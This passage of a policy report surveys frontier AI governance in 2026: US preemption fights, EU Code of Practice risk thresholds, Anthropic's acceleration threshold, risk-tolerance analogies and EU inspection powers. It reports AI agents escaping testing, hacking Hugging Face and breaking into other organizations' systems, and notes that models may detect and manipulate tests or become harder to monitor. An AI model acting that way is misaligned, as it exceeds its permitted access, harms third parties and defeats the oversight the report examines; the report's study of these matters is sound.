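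The administration had some success without one. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it with a weaker version before any court ruled. In Utah, the White House told a senior senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. Despite the White House's opposition to the bill, its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

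The effect is harder to measure across the country. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 a year earlier. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have contributed, and may also have steered legislators towards subjects that Trump had exempted, such as child safety. Illinois still passed its frontier law that month despite the pressure.

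In October 2026 the Justice Department merged the task force into a larger one that focuses on foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. The new task force took over the staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, and coordinates the department's civil suits on AI. It could still challenge a state law, which was the original task force's only job.

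Congress could settle the dispute with a statute. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill with a three-year freeze on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. In July the pair introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

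After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. This is close to automated AI research, which was on the EU's first list but not among its final four.

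Under a floor, somebody has to judge whether a state's law is more protective. This is easy if a state lowers the casualty threshold from 50 to 20, but much harder if it adds election manipulation to its definition while exempting more developers. Judges would probably have to decide cases like the second. Trahan's bill would also need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

### The missing definition of "super intelligence"

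On 29 September 2026, the day of the Accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". For now, the new term has the same meaning in federal law as the old one, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. His science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to send him a proposed legal definition.

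No definition appears to have been made public by early December 2026, though one may exist, since the adviser only had to send it to the president. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order leaves open whether the public will see the definition, and that only Congress can change the one in the statute.

A new definition of artificial intelligence from Congress would describe the technology, not its dangers. It could widen or narrow the range of products covered by federal AI laws, but it would not settle how many deaths make a catastrophe or whether manipulating an election counts as one.

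### Knowledge, votes and open procedure

Developers and evaluators can claim authority because they know the models. They see new capabilities first and are better placed than most legislators to distinguish plausible dangers from fanciful ones. Governments need their help. The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act had nothing specific on general-purpose models, and Soares reports that the AI Office's safety team has 38 people.

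Developers also have a financial interest in a short list of risks. The EU's use of independent experts partly answers that objection, but not the deeper one that nobody can determine which harms matter just from knowing what a model can do. A biologist can estimate how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, but has no special standing to decide whether biased hiring belongs on the same list.

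Defenders of expert authority can reply that experts should answer only factual questions, such as whether a risk is specific to the most advanced models. That seems right, but someone has to choose the question first, and limiting the rules to new dangers is a political decision. In the EU, elected legislators made that decision when they wrote Article 3(65).

Legislatures have the best claim to make decisions of that kind, because voters can remove legislators. Voters are also paying attention to AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

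Legislators work slowly and often write vaguely, which leaves many of the real decisions to unelected people. European lawmakers delegate such decisions but keep a veto, as Parliament does with the compute threshold. This works only if politicians have the time and knowledge to use the veto.

A legislature also answers only to its own voters, but its rules may affect people elsewhere. CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions because training costs so much. A definition in California law could therefore affect a model that people use in Texas, whose voters had no say in it. This is a good argument for a federal law.

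The technology industry argues that a federal law would keep the rules consistent. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, warned a Washington panel in December 2026 that states could adopt different definitions of AI products. So far, the three states use almost the same words to define catastrophic risk. Fiefia, on the same panel, called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so he and Schruers disagree less about catastrophic risk than their remarks suggest.

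People affected by a rule can also claim a say in it, whether or not they are experts or had a vote. They may know about harms that engineers never see. The Code's history is a reason not to rely on this claim alone, because participants had unequal influence. A large developer could threaten to weaken the whole Code by not signing, while a civil-rights group had no comparable leverage.

Open drafting still helped the weaker side. Because the experts published each version, outsiders could see that discrimination had moved down the list and could protest, and the final text partly reversed the change. Nobody can do the same with the White House's unpublished criteria for vetting models before release.

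The EU's arrangement comes closest to using all three kinds of authority well, but no elected body voted on the four compulsory risks. The Commission could give Parliament and the member states three months to object to any change to that list, as they have for the compute threshold. This would slow revisions and give lobbyists another chance to intervene, but elected politicians would at least have accepted the decision about which risks every signatory must assess.

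## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Each developer decides how likely a disaster can be before the company has to hold back its model, although EU officials can challenge that decision afterwards. The EU's Code and the laws of California, New York and Illinois set no maximum probability.

### How a signatory of the Code judges its own model

Commitment 4 of the Code's safety chapter sets out how a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. A hypothetical developer assessing the risk of biological weapons can illustrate the steps.

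The developer starts by defining risk tiers, which are levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. Samwald and colleagues require the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the developer's model has not reached. Developers can use other criteria for a risk that doesn't suit tiers, but not for the four compulsory risks. Suppose the next tier begins when novices using the model complete 40% of a set of laboratory planning tasks. In its safety framework, the developer must describe the safeguards it would need at that tier, estimate when it will have a model that reaches it, and justify why this approach keeps the risk acceptable.

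The developer then adds a safety margin, because its assessment may underestimate the risk. Testers may not have found everything the model can do, the model may improve after the test, and users may get past the safeguards. This developer chooses a margin of five percentage points, so it treats a result of 35% as 40%.

In the tests, novices complete 31% of the tasks. The developer judges the risk acceptable and releases the model. With a ten-point margin, 31% would have been too high, and the developer would have had to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before releasing the model. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size.

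The developer must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but words such as "moderate" or "unlikely" are enough. Two companies could both call an attack unlikely when one means 1 chance in 20 and the other means 1 in 20,000.

The AI Office sees this reasoning. Signatories must give it their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. They also send a report before release, though they don't have to wait for approval. The report justifies the decision in detail, names the conditions under which the justification would fail, and explains whether outsiders influenced the decision.

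Officials who disagree can investigate the developer and order corrections, and the developer can't defend itself just by saying it followed the Code. But the officials would have no figure of their own to compare with the developer's 40%. They would probably find it easier to show that the tests fell below the state of the art, the Code's standard for evaluations.

### Thresholds under the state laws

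The three states also let large developers choose the thresholds in their frameworks, and the figure of 50 casualties doesn't limit how likely a disaster may be. The duty to publish and follow a framework would not stop a company from announcing that it tolerates a 1% chance of such a disaster every year. Publication would expose the company to criticism, but the company wouldn't have to justify the 1% figure to a regulator, as a signatory of the Code must.

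Some developers give little sign of having consulted anyone else about how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for its process for setting a risk tolerance. The raters found no evidence that it had consulted the public, sought guidance from regulators or compared its tolerance with the norms of other industries.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

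Even a detailed published threshold can leave a company a lot of discretion. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI models that speed up AI research itself, which could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

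Dramatic acceleration means as much progress in one year as Anthropic would expect in two years without significant help from AI. In the policy's baseline example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of progress at that rate, compressed into one, would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic changed its position quickly in the autumn of 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of its stock-market filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it. It based that judgment on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed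 from current models. On 9 November it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The threshold's wording allowed this, and would have allowed other conclusions too:

| Wording of the threshold | What Anthropic had to decide |
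|---|---|
| "observe or expect" | Whether forecasts are enough, and how far ahead to look |
| Double the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities" | Which tests to combine, and how to weight them |
| The rate "we'd expect" without significant AI contributions | How fast research would have gone in a world that nobody can observe |
| "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation | How probable this must be, and how large a share counts |
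| Continuing the trend "seems likely" to bring more acceleration | How likely is likely enough |

Anthropic used this discretion cautiously in November. Benchmark results reflect research that has already happened, so a company that waits for them may act too late. But the same wording could have supported a delay. In August the company had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. Each figure depended on so many choices that nobody could say with confidence whether the true value was above or below two.

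Outsiders can't check the forecast behind the declaration either. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details could help other developers go faster and promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

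Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer", an employee, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board afterwards. The board has to approve the risk report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to carry out ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and log all its critical development work, using AI to search the logs for threats. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including security strong enough to keep out the most capable states, but Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them alone.

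Anthropic once made a stronger promise, described in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that AI would be safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, have some sympathy with this reasoning. In GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, though they add that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting. But the public can't depend on a limit that a company may relax when keeping to it becomes expensive.

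Anthropic has since set itself another limit that is weaker than the one it thinks right. In an essay on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, so it can still show some restraint despite competition.

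### Where public bodies set the number

In several older industries, a public body sets the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would average one such failure a century. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

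*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's workplace and industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains the reasoning behind such limits. It treats the most serious risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons, and the smallest as needing little further action. Risks in between are tolerable only if the operator has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. The highest tolerable risk of death is 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public.

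HSE has a separate criterion for disasters. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Experts estimated the danger to the people living nearby, Parliament discussed their reports, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

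HSE describes the figure as a guideline for major industrial sites, not a rigid limit, and one that may not suit very different dangers such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, its policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, which are a concern because of the number of people who could die and not because any one person faces a high risk.

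### Applying the British figure to a frontier model

If a government applied HSE's criterion to AI anyway, a developer would have to show that the yearly chance of its model causing an attack that kills 50 or more people is below 1 in 5,000 (0.02%).

The government would have to decide what the limit applies to. HSE applies it to one industrial activity, such as a chemical works. If 30 frontier models each posed the maximum allowed risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 0.6% a year, or roughly once in 170 years. A limit for the whole industry would prevent the risk from adding up this way, but somebody would have to divide it among competitors.

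The developer would also need to know how many people will try. If 100 people a year seriously attempt such an attack with the model's help, the average chance that this help makes an attempt succeed must stay below 1 in 500,000, but if only two people try, 1 in 10,000 is low enough. The developer can't find out how many people will try by testing the model. Ziosi and colleagues similarly criticize current safety frameworks for mostly using a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk and often neglecting outside factors such as who might attack.

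Measuring the chance of success is even harder. If testers staged 200 realistic attempts and all of them failed, they could be 95% confident only that the true success rate was below about 1.5%. To show with the same confidence that it was below 1 in 500,000, they would need about 1.5 million attempts without a success.

Aircraft engineers can't run a billion hours of test flights, so they measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. This works well when the failures are independent. But AI safeguards face opponents who look for a weakness they share. Suppose two filters each block 99% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, 1 request in 10,000 gets past both, but if the same trick defeats both, 1 in 100 does.

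Existing tests also become less useful as models improve. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that models had scored too close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for those tests to rule out much. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If they do, a low failure rate in testing would be weak evidence about how a model behaves in use.

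Many developers compare a model's risk with a baseline instead of estimating its total risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. When the baseline is another recent model, a gradual increase in risk is easy to miss. If each new model is 20% riskier than the last, every step may look small, but after ten releases the risk is about six times the original.

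### Should regulators set the limit now?

These gaps in the evidence are a good reason not to make 1 in 5,000 a legal pass mark for AI models yet. A developer could meet it by assuming two attempts a year instead of 100, and officials would struggle to prove that assumption wrong. A limit on deaths would also not address discrimination. A regulator could require a minimum test score instead, but the right test may change quickly. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

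British experts once raised a similar objection about nuclear power. HSE recalls that many thought quantifying risk was too uncertain and too difficult for most people to understand. It published its account of nuclear risks anyway, because it believed the public should know the size of industrial risks and how companies controlled them. The comparison with AI is limited because nuclear engineers could at least test pumps and valves separately.

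The weak evidence is a problem for anyone making the decision, so it doesn't justify leaving the decision to developers. Whenever a company releases a frontier model, someone judges that the risk is acceptable. Today that person usually works for the company, which earns money from the release, while most of the people at risk have no say. Competition makes this worse. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone unless regulators act.

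Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and which arguments are good enough. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei has gone further and proposed a law that would let regulators block a model's training, internal use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

A regulator doesn't need a reliable probability to set some limits. HSE expects companies to follow recognized good practice whatever their risk estimates are, and when uncertainty is great it may give more weight to an accident's severity than to its likelihood. The AI Office could take the same approach to the Code's four compulsory risks by setting common tiers and the minimum safeguards for each. The hypothetical developer would no longer choose both its 40% tier and its five-point margin.

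The AI Office could also ask developers for numerical risk estimates, with ranges and assumptions. These would be too rough to use as a pass-fail test for a model. But if one company put the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack at 1 in 5,000 and another put it at 1 in 50 for a similar model, officials could ask both to explain the difference.

With common tiers, a mistake by the regulator would affect every developer at once. Tiers that are too strict could hold back useful medical research, and tiers that are too lax would let dangerous models receive official approval. The AI Office would have to revise them about as often as testers replace their tests, which is a lot of work for its small safety team.

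## What may governments inspect for themselves?

The European Commission can order a developer to open its model to official testers, and can fine the company if it refuses. In Britain and the United States, government testers mostly see what developers agree to show them. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent companies many questions but had not announced a test of any model.

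### How the EU can escalate

The AI Office prefers to start with a conversation. The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" for checking compliance. If they aren't enough, the AI Act allows five further steps:

1. **Structured dialogue:** officials ask about a developer's internal testing, its safeguards and its other measures against systemic risk. They can skip this step.
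2. **Request for information (Article 91):** the Commission asks for documents and answers by a deadline. Each request must explain its purpose and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies, according to a Mondaq article on the first requests.
3. **Evaluation (Article 92):** the AI Office, or experts working for it, test the model themselves. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code.
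4. **Corrective measures (Article 93):** the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.
5. **Fines (Article 101):** the Commission can fine a company for refusing access to a model as well as for breaking the Act's other rules.

Suppose the AI Office doubts a developer's claim that its model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons. The office asks for the 200 questions used to test the model and the model's answers, but the company sends only a summary. Officials then order access to the model and watch novices plan laboratory work with it. If the novices do much better than they would with a search engine, the Commission can require stronger safeguards or take the model off the European market.

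The AI Office doesn't always have to request information from a developer before testing its model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. Officials can check whether a developer complies with the Act, but only if the information they requested was insufficient. They can also investigate a systemic risk without meeting that condition, although they must consult the AI Board.

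Outside experts can also trigger the process. Under the Act, the Commission appoints a scientific panel of up to 60 members for two years at a time. If a majority of them vote for a "qualified alert" about a model, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out this procedure. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first.

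On a full panel, an alert needs at least 31 votes. A third of the members can ask for the smaller step of requesting information from a developer, but the AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the Office has requested, so members who draft an alert on their own initiative would apparently be unpaid, which is a poor incentive for the people best placed to spot a danger that officials have missed.

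### What official testers can demand

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets detailed rules for evaluations. The Commission can demand a model's source code, its weights (the numerical values it learned in training) and access to the computers that host it. Testers can also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. Their access may include everything the developer's own employees have, and is not limited to that.

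Most private evaluators get only the access a customer has. If a filter blocks the answer to a dangerous question, they can't tell whether the model could have answered correctly. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filter and find out.

The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do. Otherwise a company could read the test questions and train its next model to do well on them. Developers are reasonably concerned about this, because logs also help them detect model theft. The regulation allows the Commission to stop logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, but the Commission itself decides how far that is.

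A developer could obstruct a test by giving officials a slow connection, so the Commission can set minimum speeds. An automated test with 1.5 million prompts takes more than 17 days at one prompt a second, but about four hours at 100 a second.

Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify the technical means and the time limit. So a developer could object to handing over its weights if customer-level access would be enough for the evaluation.

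The Commission can appoint outside experts to run tests that its own staff can't, and it has three ways to do so. It can publish a call for applicants and build a standing list, then pick people from that list later without a new selection. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. In each case, it has to check that the experts are independent of developers and can keep sensitive information secure. The standing list could save the most time, because officials could have qualified biologists or security testers ready before a crisis.

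These powers are better suited to testing a model than to finding out how a company behaved. Neither Article 92 nor the 2026 regulation explicitly lets officials enter a developer's offices or question its staff about a general-purpose model. Mondaq describes such inspections and interviews only for certain AI systems, including those made by the company that trained the underlying model. If an employee ran a harder test and left out the result, officials would have to learn of it from the documents the company sends or from a whistleblower. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

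If a model threatens serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. Besides the danger, it needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show one. Because the Act obliges developers to mitigate systemic risks, officials could often argue that the developer of a dangerous model has also breached the Act.

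Fines take longer. The Commission first sends the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer gets at least 21 days to reply. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Investigative steps such as requests for information restart that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but that must be too late, because Euractiv reported them on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

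Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests to Euractiv. Officials asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, and how they monitor a model's use after release. They also asked how much access the developers give to outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. Virkkunen didn't name the companies, but she said some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Separate questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies.

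These were "simple" requests, the mildest kind. Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company for ignoring that one.

In the summer's escapes from testing, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems. The Commission then asked both companies about these attacks, no later than 9 October, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It asked because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes.

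The Commission asked more questions on 6 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, which cases had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices since then. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen explained the extra questions to reporters in Lisbon, including a reporter from the Portuguese news site ECO. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

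That last remark shows a limit of information requests, since a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, however honest its staff are. Officials might learn more by testing the same models themselves, or by checking whether the developer's monitoring catches an agent that breaks the rules.

Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

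Any case would face a legal dispute over whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. The Act exempts some research and development before a model reaches the market. But KultureGeek points out that Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. Bloomberg's sources similarly say that an escape could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

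The Commission's reading fits Article 55 better, because the article would have little reason to mention development if the duty began only at release. The exemption is also a weaker defence if the company was already selling the model when it escaped. If the companies won, officials might be unable to inspect a powerful model that a developer uses only in its own research, even after the model had attacked someone else's computers.

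Governments may be unable to inspect some older models for a while. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

### Do officials have enough staff?

The unit that would evaluate models had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Pisonero Hernández reports for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Even on the lowest forecast, 103 models will have passed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028, about three for every member of a 36-person unit.

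Most of those models won't need a full evaluation, so the unit could concentrate on the few at the frontier. But a serious test of even one needs biologists, security specialists and engineers, who also have to read the developers' reports and answer their lawyers. The think tank Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

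The scientific panel's 60 members add expertise, but they are not equivalent to 60 extra inspectors. Under the European Commission's rules, a task normally goes to one lead expert and two contributors. A member who takes on an evaluation may also have to give up other panel work if the two conflict.

Equipment is another constraint. etailment reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Until the environments are ready, officials may have to test a model on its developer's computers, where they would depend on the company to switch off the logs.

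Pour Demain and other groups raised a related problem in an open letter to EU leaders in November. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including how much compute a developer used and what its evaluations found. Checking these claims seems a better first use of scarce staff than designing new tests. Officials could start by repeating a developer's most important test on one model to see whether they get the same result.

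### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the government, but no statute lets it demand access to a model, so it relies on agreements with developers.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, works similarly. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, and focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Biden administration started this testing and the Trump administration has continued it.

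In June 2026 President Trump added a second voluntary scheme by executive order (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, officials must design a classified test of models' capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide, in consultation with other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that a developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

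These partners get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and developers can help the government choose the partners. The law firm Pillsbury lists conditions on the government's own access that protect confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

An earlier version of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is long enough to run automated tests and try many ways around a model's safeguards, but probably too short to recruit novices and watch them work in a laboratory for several weeks.

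The division of labour between the two American schemes isn't clear. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order lists the Commerce Department among the agencies involved in benchmarking, but has the NSA director decide which models to include. The order has no specifics on safety testing.

| | EU AI Office | UK and US institutes | US order of June 2026 |
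|---|---|---|---|
| **Basis** | Statute | Agreements with developers | Voluntary framework |
| **Who chooses the models** | The AI Office | Institute and developer, by agreement | The NSA director decides which are covered; the developer decides whether to take part |
| **Access** | Can include weights, source code and everything employees can use | Whatever the agreement allows | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
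| **If a developer refuses** | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No legal penalty | No legal penalty |
| **Use so far** | Requests for information only | Tests before release | Framework designed; criteria unpublished |

One practical advantage of voluntary testing is that it can happen before release. Developers have reasons to agree to it, since government specialists may find a dangerous flaw and may have classified knowledge about attackers that no company has.

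A developer's consent to testing is least dependable when the test matters most. A company that expects a bad result, or is racing a competitor to release a model, can shorten officials' access or refuse it. Officials who want to be invited back also have a reason to avoid embarrassing the company.

### How far to rely on public inspectors

Unlike private auditors, government inspectors have the legal power to compel access and a public mandate, because an elected government answers for their work and the developer isn't their customer. Only a public authority can order a model withdrawn after a bad finding.

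Governments are at a disadvantage in hiring specialists because they can't match the high salaries and company shares that developers can offer. Bringing in outside experts on short appointments would partly solve this, though many of the best candidates will have worked for a developer recently.

The EU process has also been slow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July, and the Commission received the latest replies more than four months later. It had not yet opened formal proceedings. Some of that delay was unavoidable because the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August. But if it needs months to establish what happened, it can't rely on questionnaires to stop a dangerous release and would have to use evaluations and interim measures.

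Politics can make an inspection too lenient or too harsh. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to raise tensions further. The Commission could be tempted to soften a case for the sake of trade, or to pursue an American developer harder than a European one.

American testing is more exposed to this because a president can change it without a vote. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House was about to sign a nearly identical order in late May, and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed it. The government also buys from the developers it tests and sometimes quarrels with them. Insurance Journal reports that the defence secretary moved in March to remove Anthropic from military work, while the NSA and other agencies continued to work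 with the company. A developer in that position has to trust that officials will judge its unreleased model on safety alone.

Some secrecy is justified. Publishing the questions that a model answered about a pathogen would help attackers, and a developer could train its model to pass a published test. But if neither the criteria nor the results are public, voters can't tell a careful inspection from a superficial one. The EU publishes the scientific panel's members, their interests and most of its opinions, but Regulation 2026/1755 doesn't similarly require the results of an evaluation to be published.

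The EU has the strongest powers and should now use Article 92 to evaluate at least one frontier model, even if its staff can repeat only a few of the developer's tests. An evaluation would show whether the company provides the access the law requires, and would give officials practice before an emergency. The Commission could then publish which model it tested, which risks it examined, what access it had and what it concluded, while keeping dangerous details secret.

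## When does the law require an outside audit?

The law so far seldom requires developers to pay outsiders to check their models, which matters because the AI Office has enough staff to test only a few itself. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must have outside evaluators test their models, with two exemptions. Illinois will require annual audits from January 2028, while California and New York require none. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require annual audits and, for the largest developers, a separate judgement on whether their safeguards are good enough.

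| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ operations that meet a revenue and spending test |
| **What outsiders check** | The model | Compliance with the law and with the developer's own framework, plus internal controls | Compliance with the developer's own framework; for the largest, also whether safeguards are adequate |
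| **How often** | Before release, and again if the case for accepting the risk weakens | Every year | Every year; the check on adequacy is ongoing |
| **Who sees the result** | The AI Office | State officials and the public, with redactions | Commerce Department officials, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| **Penalty** | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

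### Outside tests under the EU Code

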